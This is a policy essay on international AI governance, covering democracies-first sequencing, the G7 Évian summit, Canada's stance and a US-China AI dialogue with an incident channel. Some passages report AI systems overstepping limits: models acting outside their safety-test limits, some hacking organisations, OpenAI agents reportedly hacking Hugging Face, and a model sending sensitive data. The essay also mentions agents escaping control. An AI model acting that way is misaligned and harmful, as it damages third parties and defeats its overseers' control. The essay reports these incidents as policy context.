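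The British government had largely stopped arguing for China's inclusion. HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, a minister's reply to a question after a January 2025 debate on Britain's economic talks with China, pointed to the AI Safety Institute, its agreement with the American institute and the number of countries that had signed at Bletchley. In March, Clark promised that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. That July, Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, repeated the objections to the Paris text and said that British AI legislation must fit "a broader global approach to AI security". A global approach leaves room for China, but neither Clark nor Twycross repeated Sunak's claim that a serious strategy has to begin with engaging every leading AI power.

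### The idea of inviting Xi to Évian

In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that Macron was considering inviting Xi to the G7 summit at Évian the following June. Asia Business Daily's *Macron Considering Inviting Xi Jinping to Next Year's G7 Summit* relayed the report, in which anonymous sources said that Macron was discussing the idea with allies, including Germany, which was generally positive. A French official said only that France wanted to work with major emerging countries willing to help correct "global imbalances", a phrase that refers mainly to trade.

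Japan objected before France had announced anything. On 3 December, as Macron began a state visit to China, Sankei Shimbun reported that Tokyo had urged caution about inviting Xi Jinping. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Urges Caution Over France's Consideration of Inviting Xi Jinping to G7* explained that Xi's presence would make it difficult for members to discuss China. Two days later, Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said publicly that Japan valued the unity of a group that shares "basic values and strategic interests". A senior Japanese official, quoted in Jiji Press' *Japan Wary of Potential G-7 Summit Invite to China* (2025), described G7 meetings as a chance "to send a clear message to China". Tokyo also directly asked Paris to consider any approach to Beijing carefully, according to government sources cited in Anadolu Agency's *Japan warns France that inviting China to next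 year's G7 summit could* (2025).

Motegi's objection was firmer than the one Nikkei had attributed to Japan in 2023, which was about timing. He appealed to shared values, so the G7 finishing a document would not resolve his objection. The difference is largely due to the forum, since Britain's summit was a new meeting on one subject, while the G7 is where Japan coordinates its China policy with its allies.

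Macron and Xi did not announce an invitation during the visit. Their *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) states that France aimed to involve China and other major emerging countries in a coordinated response to global economic problems, working with the International Monetary Fund. It mentions their 2024 declaration on AI but does not include AI in the plan for France's G7 presidency.

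In March 2026, the French presidency confirmed that China would not attend the G7's June summit. France had tried to invite Beijing, according to diplomatic sources cited in the Reuters report *G7 leaders' June summit to include India, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya* (Rose, 2026). French officials added that China still questioned the legitimacy of the G7 as a "club of rich countries". Macron therefore did more than consider inviting China, though it is unclear whether he made Xi a formal offer. Beijing's reluctance may have been enough to end the plan, regardless of Tokyo's position.

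The French government then defended the guest list with an argument Japan could also have made. An official told Rose that the invited countries were all democracies and market economies that followed the rules of international cooperation, and that France would "engage" China through separate channels. France has continued to convene others on AI, and China has not signed the Paris Call that France hosted in November 2026.

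### Trade and national standing

Governments that wanted China included in the discussions had other things to gain from it. The evidence that these gains motivated them is stronger for France than for Britain.

Sunak spoke openly about the economic benefits of hosting, saying that making Britain a global leader in safe AI would attract "new jobs and investment". This explains why he wanted a summit, but not why he wanted China there. Chatham House argued at the time that China's attendance would help Britain assert its role in governing AI, as several G7 leaders were expected to miss Bletchley. The RUSI commentary also pointed to status. The EU and the United States were preparing an AI code of conduct in a council to which Britain did not belong, and the summit was one way for Britain to avoid looking like a bystander. These are reasonable inferences by analysts, but no minister described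 the invitation in such terms.

Trade was part of Britain's China policy, but neither Cleverly nor Sunak said anything that connected the AI invitation to a commercial deal. When Cleverly listed licences worth £600 million for British institutions to launch fund management companies in China among the successes of engagement, he was describing the whole relationship, months before the invitation.

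Macron's interest in having Beijing present clearly went beyond AI safety. The best evidence is that he sought China's attendance at Évian, a summit about trade and economic imbalances. Bloomberg suggested that he hoped to give new purpose to a G7 that was losing influence, with his final term due to end in 2027. On AI, he wanted Europe to be a third force. In an interview reported by NBC Los Angeles in May 2024, the same month as his declaration with Xi, he called it "insane" that the technology giants should all be Chinese or American. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, saw a similar opportunity for France but thought the country still had to sharpen its alternative vision.

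A host can seek prestige and still be right about the danger, so these motives do not refute the safety argument, but they affect what the host is likely to accept. A government that mainly wants prestige can be satisfied with a senior Chinese guest and a signature, and France obtained both in Paris. If the safety argument is right, governments need to keep working on risks and emergencies, and the Paris statement contained no new procedure for either.

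## The case for agreement among democracies first

Sunak argued that any serious AI strategy had to include an attempt to engage China. Those who want democracies to agree first worry more about what the democracies would have left if talks with China failed.

### The sequencing argument

Governments that want democracies to agree first can still accept that AI risks cross borders and that China will matter to any lasting arrangement. They argue that states with shared values can agree faster and on more, and that a common position then gives them influence in dealing with Beijing. In their view, inviting China early would allow it to dilute the text or play the allies against each other.

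International forums of this kind usually work by consensus, so any participant can block a clause. A new participant can therefore remove clauses but cannot add any that the others reject. Suppose seven democracies would agree to make AI developers test models before release, report serious incidents to other governments, admit outside testers and avoid undermining democratic values, but China would accept only the first two duties. If all eight negotiate together, they can agree on at most two duties, and on none if the talks break down. If the seven adopt all four and then approach China, it can sign, stay out or ask for changes, and the seven keep their text whatever it decides.

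Reaching agreement among democracies first changes the outcome of talks with China even if no government changes its position, because the democracies have their own agreement to fall back on. It also makes them harder to divide. Beijing could offer one government better market access in return for help removing a clause, but accepting would be more embarrassing for a government that had already signed that clause with its allies.

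The G7's record supports only part of this argument. The Hiroshima process took just over five months to produce its code of conduct. Britain took slightly less time to go from announcing its summit to obtaining China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration. The democracies did agree on more, including the code's instruction on democratic values. But the code is voluntary guidance for companies, and the G7 governments might have been slower to agree on duties for themselves.

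The argument also depends on the democracies finishing their text and on that text being worth having while China remains outside it. Supporters cannot take either for granted.

### Japan and the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan had the most to lose from an early invitation to China, since the Hiroshima process was its main contribution to governing AI. After its reported objection in August 2023, Japan promoted the process in a way that closely followed the sequencing argument. In May 2024, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Paris with 49 countries and regions. Governments that join support principles the G7 has already written, and they do not get a chance to rewrite them.

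A weakness of this method is that governments that did not help draft a text may support it without feeling bound by it. Even the G7 leaders have not shown much attachment to this text, and they omitted the process from their Évian texts.

Japan's conduct towards China has varied with the forum. It attended the Bletchley summit alongside China, and both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, so Japan is willing to sign texts on AI with China. It was much firmer when France considered inviting Xi to the G7 summit in Évian, but Motegi was then defending the G7 itself, so his remarks do not establish Japan's policy on AI forums in general.

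### How the International Network began

The International Network followed the same order for testing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The United States hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco that November and served as its first chair. Kenya joined as a founding member, while Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

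In the Network's mission statement, the members planned to pursue research, develop common testing practices, work towards shared guidance and help countries at all levels of development take part. They did not explain China's absence. The Bletchley testing statement had come closer to giving a reason with its condition about aligned interests.

A likely reason for China's exclusion is that several members' institutes worked with their security services and had early access to companies' unreleased models, and would not have risked that cooperation or access by admitting China. China also had no single institute that was an obvious counterpart to the British and American ones. This practical difficulty is a less likely reason, and cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Australia joined without a dedicated institute.

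The Network's first joint exercise did not need such caution. American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone could download and run. They tested areas such as general knowledge and performance in different languages. Chinese researchers could have run the same tests on the same model without learning any secrets. The case for excluding China is much stronger for tests of unreleased models or dangerous skills, but a network doing both kinds of work could have admitted China only to the less sensitive kind. The founders chose a single membership for all its work, which was simpler and let members build trust before the work became sensitive.

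Singapore's membership shows that "democracies first" is a loose label. The same party has won every general election there since independence, and few scholars would call the country a full democracy. Its main similarities to the other members are technical skill and close relations with the United States.

### The Évian summit

Much of the discussion at the G7 summit of June 2026 was about whether America's allies would be able to use American models at all. Yet the setting seemed well suited to democracies agreeing on rules before involving China, which was absent. The heads of the leading AI companies were also there to discuss rules with the leaders.

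On 12 June, three days before the summit opened, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Trump, citing national security, ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them. The order covered non-Americans inside the United States as well as abroad, which forced Anthropic to suspend access for every customer, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Mythos can find flaws in computer code. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that provide health care, power and water, had been using it to check their own systems.

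The allies responded by asking for an exception. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report based on three diplomatic sources, described a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. National representatives discussed it mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner on 15 June. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official would say only that the president's team was communicating openly with allies and remained committed to addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

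Trusted-partner access would give a group of democracies something valuable to share, which the Hiroshima process never had. A country might accept strict rules on testing and security in return for the best tools for defending its hospitals and banks. But The Jerusalem Post presented the plan as a way for G7 countries to build defences against rivals such as China, and such a scheme could hardly admit China later. The plan also gave Washington more power over its allies than it gave them over Beijing, since the United States would decide whom to trust and could presumably change its mind. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told Chan that the affair showed that Europe or Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position".

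On 17 June the leaders held a closed working lunch with the executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A smaller company came from each of the other six G7 countries: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain.

At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Altman called for an international forum on testing, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a CNBC report citing two anonymous people who knew of the discussions. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) instead attributes the call for a coalition to all three men. The difference matters because a testing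 forum could be open to China, while a US-led coalition probably would not be. Constantin's article is the better source on this point because it separates the two proposals and says where its information came from.

Amodei had already made the case for a coalition of this kind in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would secure the AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly and limit their adversaries' access to advanced chips. They would then offer the benefits to a growing group of countries in return for support. He hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually prefer the same bargain to continued competition. In this version of the sequencing argument, the most ambitious one, the democracies' leverage comes from superior technology as well as from agreement.

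Both men also had commercial reasons to favour the idea. Rules written in Washington would probably suit companies that already deal with the American government, and limits on chips hold back their Chinese competitors. But Amodei proposed that the American government should lead while Anthropic was in open dispute with it, so he was not simply trying to please a friendly regulator.

Canada supported the proposal, according to Constantin, but the lunch produced no binding commitment. In the summit's nine declarations, the leaders were more definite about protecting children. They called for age-appropriate AI systems and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also wanted to replace separate national rules with a compatible framework "among advanced economies", in the words of Tanner and colleagues. The G7 can still agree on a common approach before taking it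 to others, at least on a subject where its members are not competing for power.

On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up work on its planned global AI body and that every country was welcome, as Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. The sequencing argument tends to assume that China will still be willing to negotiate once the democracies have agreed. If China has its own members and they have agreed on a text by then, it too will have something to fall back on.

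### Canada's two approaches

Canada's support for an American-led coalition was surprising, because its prime minister, Mark Carney, had spent the preceding weeks warning about dependence on foreign AI. When he presented a national AI strategy in early June, he said that others could "weaponise" the technology against Canadians, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). Chan reported that Carney's government also planned to help other middle powers build an alternative to the largest AI companies. On his way to Évian, Carney told reporters that the suspension of Anthropic's models showed the need to "build out and diversify". In Dublin, he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI".

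These positions can be compatible. A coalition would give Canada a say in American decisions, and the alternative would protect Canada if Washington ignored its views. In either case, Canada's first partners would be other democracies.

Carney raised AI governance with Xi on 17 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. When they met in January, the two had affirmed their commitment to multilateralism, and Carney had welcomed closer contact on security matters, including cybercrime, according to the Canadian government's account of the meeting. "The absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk," Carney told reporters the day after the November talks, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Carney tells Pacific Rim businesses that China’s growth a model for Canada* (2026). He said he had used the talks to share Canada's views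 on "a model for how this governance can be developed". He was concerned about economic and biological risks, as well as democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

The fullest description of Carney's model comes from EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), which summarised the Canadian government's statement and other news reports. Carney proposed that countries begin by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. He and Xi agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. The Canadian statement named no coordinating body and set no timetable, and the reports did not explain who would organise the work or how countries would take part.

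According to Tanner and colleagues, sharing information about incidents had also been one of the main AI topics at Évian. Carney may therefore have taken to Beijing an idea that G7 members had discussed among themselves five months earlier, which is roughly what the sequencing argument recommends. But the G7 had not settled on a common procedure by then, and Carney did not claim to speak for anyone but Canada.

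Carney was also in Shenzhen to do business. During the visit, Canada agreed to drop some restrictions on Chinese steel and aluminium in exchange for better access for its pork and other farm products. The same announcement included an AI partnership, although Carney had earlier said that AI, critical minerals and defence were closed to Chinese investment. Those who want democracies to agree first among themselves worry about visits like this one, where one ally discusses AI with Beijing while seeking trade concessions. There is no sign that Carney gave up anything on AI in return for market access. But Chinese state media could use the visit to present Canada as a willing partner. Xinhua's *"Openness, innovation, and cooperation" crucial to Asia-Pacific development, says Canadian PM* (2026) reported that Carney had listed AI among the fields in which Asia-Pacific economies had deepened their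 cooperation, but did not mention his warning about the risks.

Carney presented his policy as a matter of degree. Canada would adjust its relations according to "the values that we share", he said in French, giving the EU's press freedom as an example. He described the relationship with China as "a stabilization of the relationship first and a gradual opening", following a diplomatic crisis that began in 2018 and concerns about Chinese interference in Canada, which Beijing denies. On this view, Canada can discuss the dangers of AI with China now, without waiting for the G7 to agree, while keeping China out of the Canadian AI industry.

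### Germany, Italy, the EU and Australia

The other governments' positions must be inferred mostly from what they have joined and signed, which is weaker evidence than a stated policy.

Germany has engaged with China on AI while also joining an American-led technology group. It was reportedly positive about inviting Xi to Évian, and it signed the Paris statement alongside China. In June 2026, less than two weeks after the Évian summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy by any usual standard. Washington evidently cares more about alignment on supply chains than about whether its partners are democracies. Germany's decision shows that it wants to be part of the American supply chain, but joining does not prevent it from discussing AI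 safety with China.

Italy backed the Bletchley testing statement and the Seoul declaration, neither of which included China, and then signed the Paris statement, which did. It also held the G7 presidency in 2024, when the OECD ran a trial of the Hiroshima reporting framework. This record fits a government that supports the G7's work and does not object to signing a general text with China. It does not show which Italy would put first if it had to choose.

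The EU's position is clearer because it has legislated. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer that does so must follow rules China had no part in writing. This gives the EU more influence than a voluntary code could, at least over developers that want European customers. The EU reportedly resisted China's presence at Bletchley in 2023, which would be consistent with wanting to settle its own rules first, since the AI Act was still under negotiation. It has since also joined Pax Silica and sought access to Mythos to study its risks.

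Yet the EU takes part in forums that include China. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, its representative called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Such a baseline is useful only if rivals also accept it, so the request fits the British case for early inclusion better than the Japanese case for agreement among democracies first.

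Australia is not in the G7 but has joined almost every smaller group that G7 members have formed on AI safety. It took part in Sunak's sessions for like-minded governments, backed the testing statement and was a founding member of the International Network. It also signed the Bletchley and Paris texts with China. Its record looks much like Japan's, except that Japan objected publicly.

### Democracies first or democracies only

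A "democracies first" policy implies that China will be included later, unlike a "democracies only" policy, which restricts membership. While the democracies are still talking, observers can tell the two policies apart only if there is a stated condition for admitting China.

Japan came closest to setting a condition in 2023, when Nikkei reported its view that the G7 should reach some consensus before top-level talks with China. Only the G7 could meet that condition, and it arguably did so that October, two days before Japan sat down with China. Motegi's appeal to shared values would in effect limit the G7 itself to democracies, excluding China unless it changes its political system.

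The Bletchley testing statement included aligned interests as a criterion but did not specify how a government could show that it had them. The reports on trusted-partner access do not specify what would make a partner trusted. Carney said that shared values affect how close Canada's relations with a country should be, but he did not say when China would qualify for closer relations.

Amodei set a very demanding condition in his essay. China would have to give up competing with the democracies in exchange for a share of the benefits. The Chinese government would probably see this as surrender, and the condition concerns the balance of power more than the safety of any model. Amodei was also writing as a company's chief executive and could not commit a government to keep its side of the bargain.

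The G7 could set a narrower condition for including China. In 1989 it created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, without China. The task force admitted China in 2007, after assessors had checked Chinese law and practice against standards that the original members had written. An equivalent for AI might require China to report serious incidents and let outside testers examine its developers' strongest models before release. Chinese officials would then know how to gain a seat, and the G7 countries would have to accept the same inspections. Their reluctance to do so may be one reason such conditions are rare.

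The larger difficulty is that the democracies have not agreed among themselves. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement that the other five G7 members accepted, and the Évian lunch ended without commitments. At the APEC summit where Carney called for global governance, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026). If including China must wait for an agreement that the G7's most powerful member does not want, it could be delayed indefinitely.

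Britain plans to make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the Group of 20 and to seek shared principles and standards there, according to EconoTimes. China is a member of that group, so the democracies may have to decide within about a year what they want to propose.

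## The American preference for direct talks with China over global rules

An agreement among democracies on frontier AI would have little effect without the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. The Trump administration rejects global rules for those models, but in 2026 it agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a line for reporting serious incidents.

### From Geneva to Paris

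President Joe Biden's administration engaged China on AI through both international forums and direct talks. It signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China at the start of November 2023. Later that month, Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's commentary *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a constructive exchange there on technical risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. On those concerns, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides announced no agreement.

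Biden and Xi themselves went a little further when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But after Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments never scheduled the planned second round of talks, and the dialogue lapsed.

Vance presented the new administration's approach at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He cautioned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes, which he said exported cheap, subsidised technology to gain a hold over other countries' information systems. His examples, security cameras and 5G equipment, made it clear that he meant China.

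The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement, though China and most other G7 members signed it. Judging by Vance's speech, the administration objected mainly to the statement's move towards international governance of an industry that American companies lead.

Vance warned against depending on authoritarian governments for technology, which does not rule out talks with Beijing. A government can refuse to buy Chinese network equipment and still call Chinese officials about a cyberattack.

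### Partners without global rules

At the G7's June 2025 summit in Canada, Trump said that adding China to the group was "not a bad idea". No proposal followed, so the remark is weak evidence of policy. But it suggests that he was relaxed about China's presence in Western forums and does not share Motegi's view of the G7 as a group defined by common values.

The administration was more critical of what such forums produce. In its AI action plan of July 2025, it listed the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks. It objected that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. This criticism applied to the Hiroshima code, which the United States had endorsed under Biden.

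Washington has preferred to organise its partners around supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica for this purpose in December 2025, with Japan and Britain among the first countries to join. A government can join without accepting any rule on how developers test their models. The trusted-partner access discussed at Évian would work similarly, since allies would receive American technology on terms set by Washington.

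### The channel to Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American voice on the subject, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University points out that this focus on non-state actors moved the conversation away from what the two governments might do to each other.

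There was little public follow-up for several weeks. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. Later that month, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would hold the first such dialogue of Trump's presidency before Xi's visit to Washington.

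Meanwhile, Bessent kept describing China as the chief danger. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Less than two weeks before the talks, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Three American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

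Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. Chinese state media said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

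The negotiators left US chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving chips out made agreement easier but removed one of the subjects China cared about most. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the week.

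Trump rejected AI regulation that week. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before Xi joined him at the White House, he wrote online that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the US Department of Justice. When the two leaders appeared together, Xi said that their countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". China's commerce ministry confirmed the same day that the New York meeting had been the first dialogue.

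The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council published almost the same text the next day but used "AI" throughout, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

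*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's own text did not use that name. One government's account of what the other has accepted therefore needs checking, even on a point as small as a name.

Berkowitz also found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A week later, in Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose. The leaders had perhaps agreed on a channel before their officials had agreed on how to use it. Bessent was clearer about the subject matter, which included AI agents that escape control and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber or biological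 attacks.

On 10 November Bessent added an aim beyond emergencies, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain and its partners had discussed a similar subject without China on the second day at Bletchley. Exchanging methods is a smaller step than exchanging results, but the United States was now prepared to discuss testing bilaterally with Beijing, while China remained outside the International Network.

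### How much a hotline can do

An alert system could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's computers during a test. Chinese officials would see an attack from American machines and might think Washington had ordered it. An early call would give them another explanation before they retaliated. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the system would require both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

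The example is plausible. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Some of the models hacked other organisations.

Sun wanted the governments to name contact points, agree on how to classify incidents and write emergency procedures. Past communication lines between Washington and Beijing show why these details matter. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the governments could easily set up the AI communication system but doubted that they would use it effectively. He also noted that it left out private companies.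 This is a serious gap, because a developer will often know before its government that a model has escaped.

Nothing would keep the channel open if the leaders' attitudes changed, either. It rests on the same kind of understanding between leaders as the Geneva dialogue, which lapsed when one president replaced another. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. Two or three meetings in a year begin to establish that habit.

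### Trump and Xi at APEC

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, and that "we have to be very careful in managing those". He then opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology, and said the United States would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He announced no new measure.

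Xi used his speech to the summit mainly to promote AI as a source of economic growth. He urged the region's economies to upgrade their industries with AI and to improve cross-border data flows, and he offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. He also called for the United States and China to deal with AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

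Trump's and Xi's positions overlapped more than they appeared to in the headlines. Trump accepted that someone must manage the dangers but objected to using regulation to do it. Xi asked for coordination between the two governments, which Trump had already accepted in September. Trump disagreed much more with Carney, who wanted global governance.

After returning home, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This commitment sounds much broader than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described it more narrowly, as a promise that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.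 The narrower version might allow a drone to pick its own target in a small clash, which the broader version would forbid.

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The account of the understanding also relies on Bessent's word, and a Chinese text would be useful given the disagreement over the name "super intelligence".

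The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

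### The case for dealing with China directly

Bessent's remarks from May to November together make a coherent case for this policy, though American officials have not explained it in a single document.

Much of the case rests on the American lead in AI. In May, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China wanted to talk about guardrails for the same reason. In November he told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. If he is right, an agreement that slowed American companies would deprive Washington of both its bargaining power and its protection. Trump put the point more simply when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that German Marshall Fund analyst Welch quotes.

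The size of the American lead is open to dispute. Fudan University cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on a popular benchmark in March, although American private investment was about 23 times China's. Bessent himself told Brown that Chinese models were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones.

He gave Brown a second explanation of why China had agreed to talk, which fits poorly with the first. The Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", he said, and had found out partly through an incident in which Moonshot's model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. On this account, Beijing became interested in safety because its own models had become strong enough to worry it. Its interest should then grow as it catches up, and the United States would not need to stay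 far ahead to keep it talking.

Trump objects to sharing decisions about AI companies with other countries, but his administration is willing to intervene itself. Bessent said that government reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to step in if a laboratory pressed on despite safety concerns. Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." In June the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its best models within days.

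There is a reasonable argument for the American preference. American courts, journalists and members of Congress would hold Washington to a global rule, with help from company records and whistleblowers. Few people could do the same in Beijing. A binding limit might therefore restrain American developers more than Chinese ones, even if both governments signed it in good faith. An incident alert avoids this problem because a government only has to give a warning when something has gone wrong, and no company has to change its plans. Trump could therefore reject a "globalist scheme" and accept the alert channel later the same week without contradicting himself, although Roytburg saw a mismatch between his public posture and private diplomacy.

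The argument is weaker against rules that both sides could check. Amodei proposed such rules to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He wanted countries to begin with small agreements acceptable to all, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States has started with the alert system and with one partner, and has not taken up verification, which would address its own complaint.

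One reason to talk only to China is that it and the United States hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an understanding between them covers most of the places where the next dangerous model could appear. Two governments can also settle a procedure faster than 193 can, and can discuss failures that neither would describe to a large audience.

Some American specialists value the talks for what they reveal. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". In Chow's report, she argued that Washington learns through talks where Chinese AI is going, what its weaknesses are and how to exploit them. This gives American hawks a good reason to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

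A deal between the two governments is least effective at controlling open-weight models. As Bessent said, anyone in the world can import a Chinese model without guardrails. If a group in a third country uses one to attack a bank, Beijing may know no more about it than Washington, and neither government can recall the model.

### The allies' place in a two-power deal

America's allies have worried about a private US bargain with Beijing since well before the AI dialogue. In October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced online that the "G2" would be convening. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who worked on Asia policy in Biden's White House, said the phrase had caused anxiety among allied governments, which feared US deals with China at their expense.

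On AI, the first thing the other G7 countries could lose is information. If a Chinese model helped criminals shut down hospitals in Germany and Canada, China might warn the United States, but the September announcement doesn't oblige either country to tell Germany or Canada. The United States would probably pass the warning on, since it shares intelligence with its allies every day, but they would still depend on its goodwill, as they did in June for access to Anthropic's models.

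The United States and China could also settle matters on which the allies' interests differ from theirs. Clément Delangue, the French chief executive of the AI platform Hugging Face, described such a case to the Security Council. OpenAI's agents had hacked his company in July, and when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue considered control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, Roytburg reported. Washington and Beijing have not discussed limiting open models in any announced text. But if they agreed to limit them, users in France or Japan would lose a tool without having had a say in the decision.

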